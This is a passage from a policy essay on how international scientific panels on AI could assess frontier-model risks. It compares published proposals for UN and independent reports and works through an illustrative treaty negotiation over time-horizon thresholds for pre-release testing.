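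Governments could start on such an annex before there is a treaty. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* proposes a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework" as the first annex to a roadmap for the Dialogue. The UN Panel and regulators would develop the framework, which would contain a common testing method, shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements. The framework would suit governments that are not ready for binding limits. But the General Assembly would probably have to widen the Panel's mandate first, because designing tests goes beyond reviewing existing research.

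Of the safeguards against capture, published declarations of interests carry over unchanged. Limits on members' nationality also carry over, but they do little to restrain companies. The ozone committees' mixed teams of industry experts would need to include independent evaluators, because rival AI developers may all oppose the same limit. Independent replication carries over only where testers can get access, which excludes models that developers keep to themselves.

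### One report or two

After a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, Pouget and colleagues argued in a paper that no single body can be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. Wide participation brings political support but slows the work, and a rule that admits only peer-reviewed research excludes the newest company data.

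They therefore recommend two reports. The UN would write a broad one over several years, with governments involved throughout, as they are at the IPCC. Another organisation would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, with independent academics controlling the text. The two organisations could share advisers and sign a formal agreement, but neither would have to wait for the other.

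Finding a host for the yearly report is harder. The network of AI safety institutes has close contact with developers but includes only a few countries, mostly wealthy and friendly ones. The OECD has long produced yearly technical reports but is unlikely to include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that links scientific organisations, is more inclusive but often gets its money project by project.

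Governments instead set up the UN Panel, which has the broad subject that the proposal gave to the UN and the yearly schedule and independence that it gave to the other body. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the content on risk and also lack the political support that government involvement brings. The warning about political support looks right so far, since no government has had to accept the July findings. The warning about diluted content is less convincing. The July report says little about security, but the Panel's September brief dealt with loss of control in detail. A report that governments helped to write over several years could not have covered that summer's incident so soon.

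Morse and colleagues, writing for the same Oxford initiative in April 2025, proposed a UN body intended to combine speed and political support. Its annual report would be written by 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government, and a council of 40 governments would vote on it. Working groups would publish findings every six months and could issue special reports in between.

This plan's most useful feature is that working groups would release preliminary drafts before the council voted, so a political dispute could not hold back the evidence. It also handles companies sensibly. Up to three members of each working group could have industry ties, and a separate industry council could add footnotes to the annual report if its members agreed unanimously, so readers could see which objections came from companies. But six months is still too slow for the figures, because AI time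 horizons would grow about 3.2-fold over that period at METR's latest doubling time.

The two proposals disagree about how closely the UN should work with the Safety Report. Morse and colleagues want the UK AI Security Institute, which organised the first full edition, to help lead the working group on capabilities, partly so that the two reports could merge if governments wanted. Pouget and colleagues warn that too close a link could slow the independent report and make some governments feel excluded from the UN report. Keeping the reports separate seems better, because the US government already rejects the UN Panel and might reject a merged report for the same reason. Separate reports also give diplomats a second source, although Yoshua Bengio's role in both weakens that benefit.

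Other writers doubt that a broadly representative panel can do this work. Ho and colleagues worried that politics and limited scientific understanding might prevent it from reaching consensus, and suggested that fast progress might call for less formal panels with less political authority. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds a similar tension in the Global Dialogue, where including every country gives the forum legitimacy but makes agreement harder.

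Formal membership does not guarantee equal participation either. Chatham House's commentary *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that meetings in Geneva and New York can exclude people who lack money or a visa. Small delegations would find short written updates easier to follow than another meeting.

These proposals come from an overlapping group of people. Robert Trager, of Oxford, co-wrote the 2023, 2024 and 2025 papers, and Bengio co-wrote the first. Agreement among the three papers should therefore not count as three separate opinions.

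### Global or national evidence

A panel must also decide whether to assess AI for the world as a whole or country by country. In the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University describes four arrangements that international bodies already use:

- The UN collects and analyses the evidence for the whole world, as in climate science.
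- The UN assesses individual countries, as it does for food shortages. Crossing a set level on a five-level scale can trigger help.
- Countries assess themselves and report to the UN, as they do on epidemics.
- The UN supplies the data, and countries draw their own conclusions.

Fournier-Tombs expects the UN Panel to start with a global assessment and suggests it add national ones over time. Countries differ in how much they use AI, how much risk they accept and which rules they have, so a global average would not show whether a particular country's rules work. An outside observatory, such as the OECD's or UNESCO's, could gather the national data for the Panel.

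Whether to use a global figure or national evidence should depend on the question. A model's ability to find flaws in software is much the same across countries, so one global figure is enough. Only national evidence can show the likely damage, because that depends on local defences, which services run the vulnerable software, and how well safeguards work in local languages.

National self-reporting would fail for frontier capabilities. The United States and China would report on their own companies, and the other 191 UN members could add little about models they had never tested. Fournier-Tombs also warns that national reports vary in quality and can arrive late or incomplete.

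She also wants measurements that can be repeated each year, so that governments can see whether policy has reduced a risk. This is difficult when the best models soon score nearly full marks on a test and it has to be replaced. A panel could run the old and new tests side by side for one edition before dropping the old one.

### An illustrative twelve-month negotiation

The following timetable is an illustration, not a published proposal. Twelve months is close to what the UN has allowed for its own talks. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the General Assembly's president appointed the new co-chairs of the Global Dialogue on 16 October 2026, and their work feeds into a review in September 2027.

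Suppose the United States, China and 20 other countries are negotiating rules on testing frontier models before release. A draft article would require outside tests for any model with a time horizon above 250 hours. The parties start from a horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, and expect it to double every 3.6 months.

| Month | Step | Expected time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First session adopts the rules for evidence | 40 hours |
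| 4 | Second session | 71 hours |
| 7 | Third session | 127 hours |
| 10 | Fourth session | 226 hours |
| 12 | Signature | 333 hours |

Two weeks before each session, a technical group issues a dated baseline, which stays fixed until the next session unless the parties reopen it. Delegates can then argue about the text without having to deal with new figures each day. The group has six members, two from each of the leading powers and two from other countries. Adopting a baseline takes four votes, so neither power can block it alone.

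Every month the group also publishes a data note of about two pages. It lists new results with the model, date, test conditions and margin of error, and records whether anyone outside the company has repeated them. It contains no forecasts or advice. Members who disagree with a baseline can attach a page explaining why.

In the first session, the parties also agree on a trigger for reopening the baseline early. Two evaluators must each find a time horizon at least twice the level expected for that month, with the lower end of each margin of error above the expected level. The trigger compares results with a trend from the same test, so a shared error in the human timings cancels out. A serious incident is a second trigger.

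In month five, a company releases a model and reports that it has a time horizon of about 300 hours. The trend predicted 86 hours for that month, so the reported result is roughly six and a half months ahead of the trend. The next data note lists the result as unconfirmed.

Two evaluators, one from each leading power, then test the model for three weeks. Their estimates are 280 and 320 hours, with lower bounds of 130 and 150. Both results meet the trigger, and the group issues a revised baseline within another two weeks. Until then, the 71-hour baseline remains in force, along with any interim promises the parties have made.

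The procedure works well at this point. Nobody has to admit that the old baseline was wrong, because it was correct as of its date. Talks on the incident-reporting articles can continue because those articles do not depend on the time horizon. One member of the technical group objects that all the tasks were in English and asks for them to be repeated in Chinese, and the next data note can include the result.

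The surprise still creates a problem for the draft article, because delegates had expected the first model to cross the 250-hour limit between the fourth session and signature, and one that probably exceeds it is already on sale. They now have to make two decisions that evidence alone can't settle: whether the rule covers existing models, and what to do when the best estimate is above the limit but the margin of error extends well below it.

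A determined state could block the process in several ways. It could refuse to adopt the rules in month one, before any procedure constrained it. If the jump came from a model that was not yet public, it could also cite national security and deny the foreign evaluator access. Provided outsiders know the model exists, the rules could discourage such a refusal by letting the group publish its highest reasonable estimate after 30 days without access. Refusing a test would then usually produce a less favourable figure.

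The state could also delay naming its evaluator, but the parties can prevent this by agreeing on a reserve evaluator from a third country. Or it could declare the model a military system and exclude it from the talks. Reserve evaluators and deadlines would not help in that case, because the exclusion would be a decision about the scope of the treaty.

Under the voting rule, four members could outvote the two from one leading power, producing a valid baseline that that power's government might refuse to use. Requiring at least one vote from each power would prevent this but would give each a veto. Even in a negotiation that needs both powers, the majority rule is probably better, because the other delegations would at least have a current figure and a written reason for the objection.
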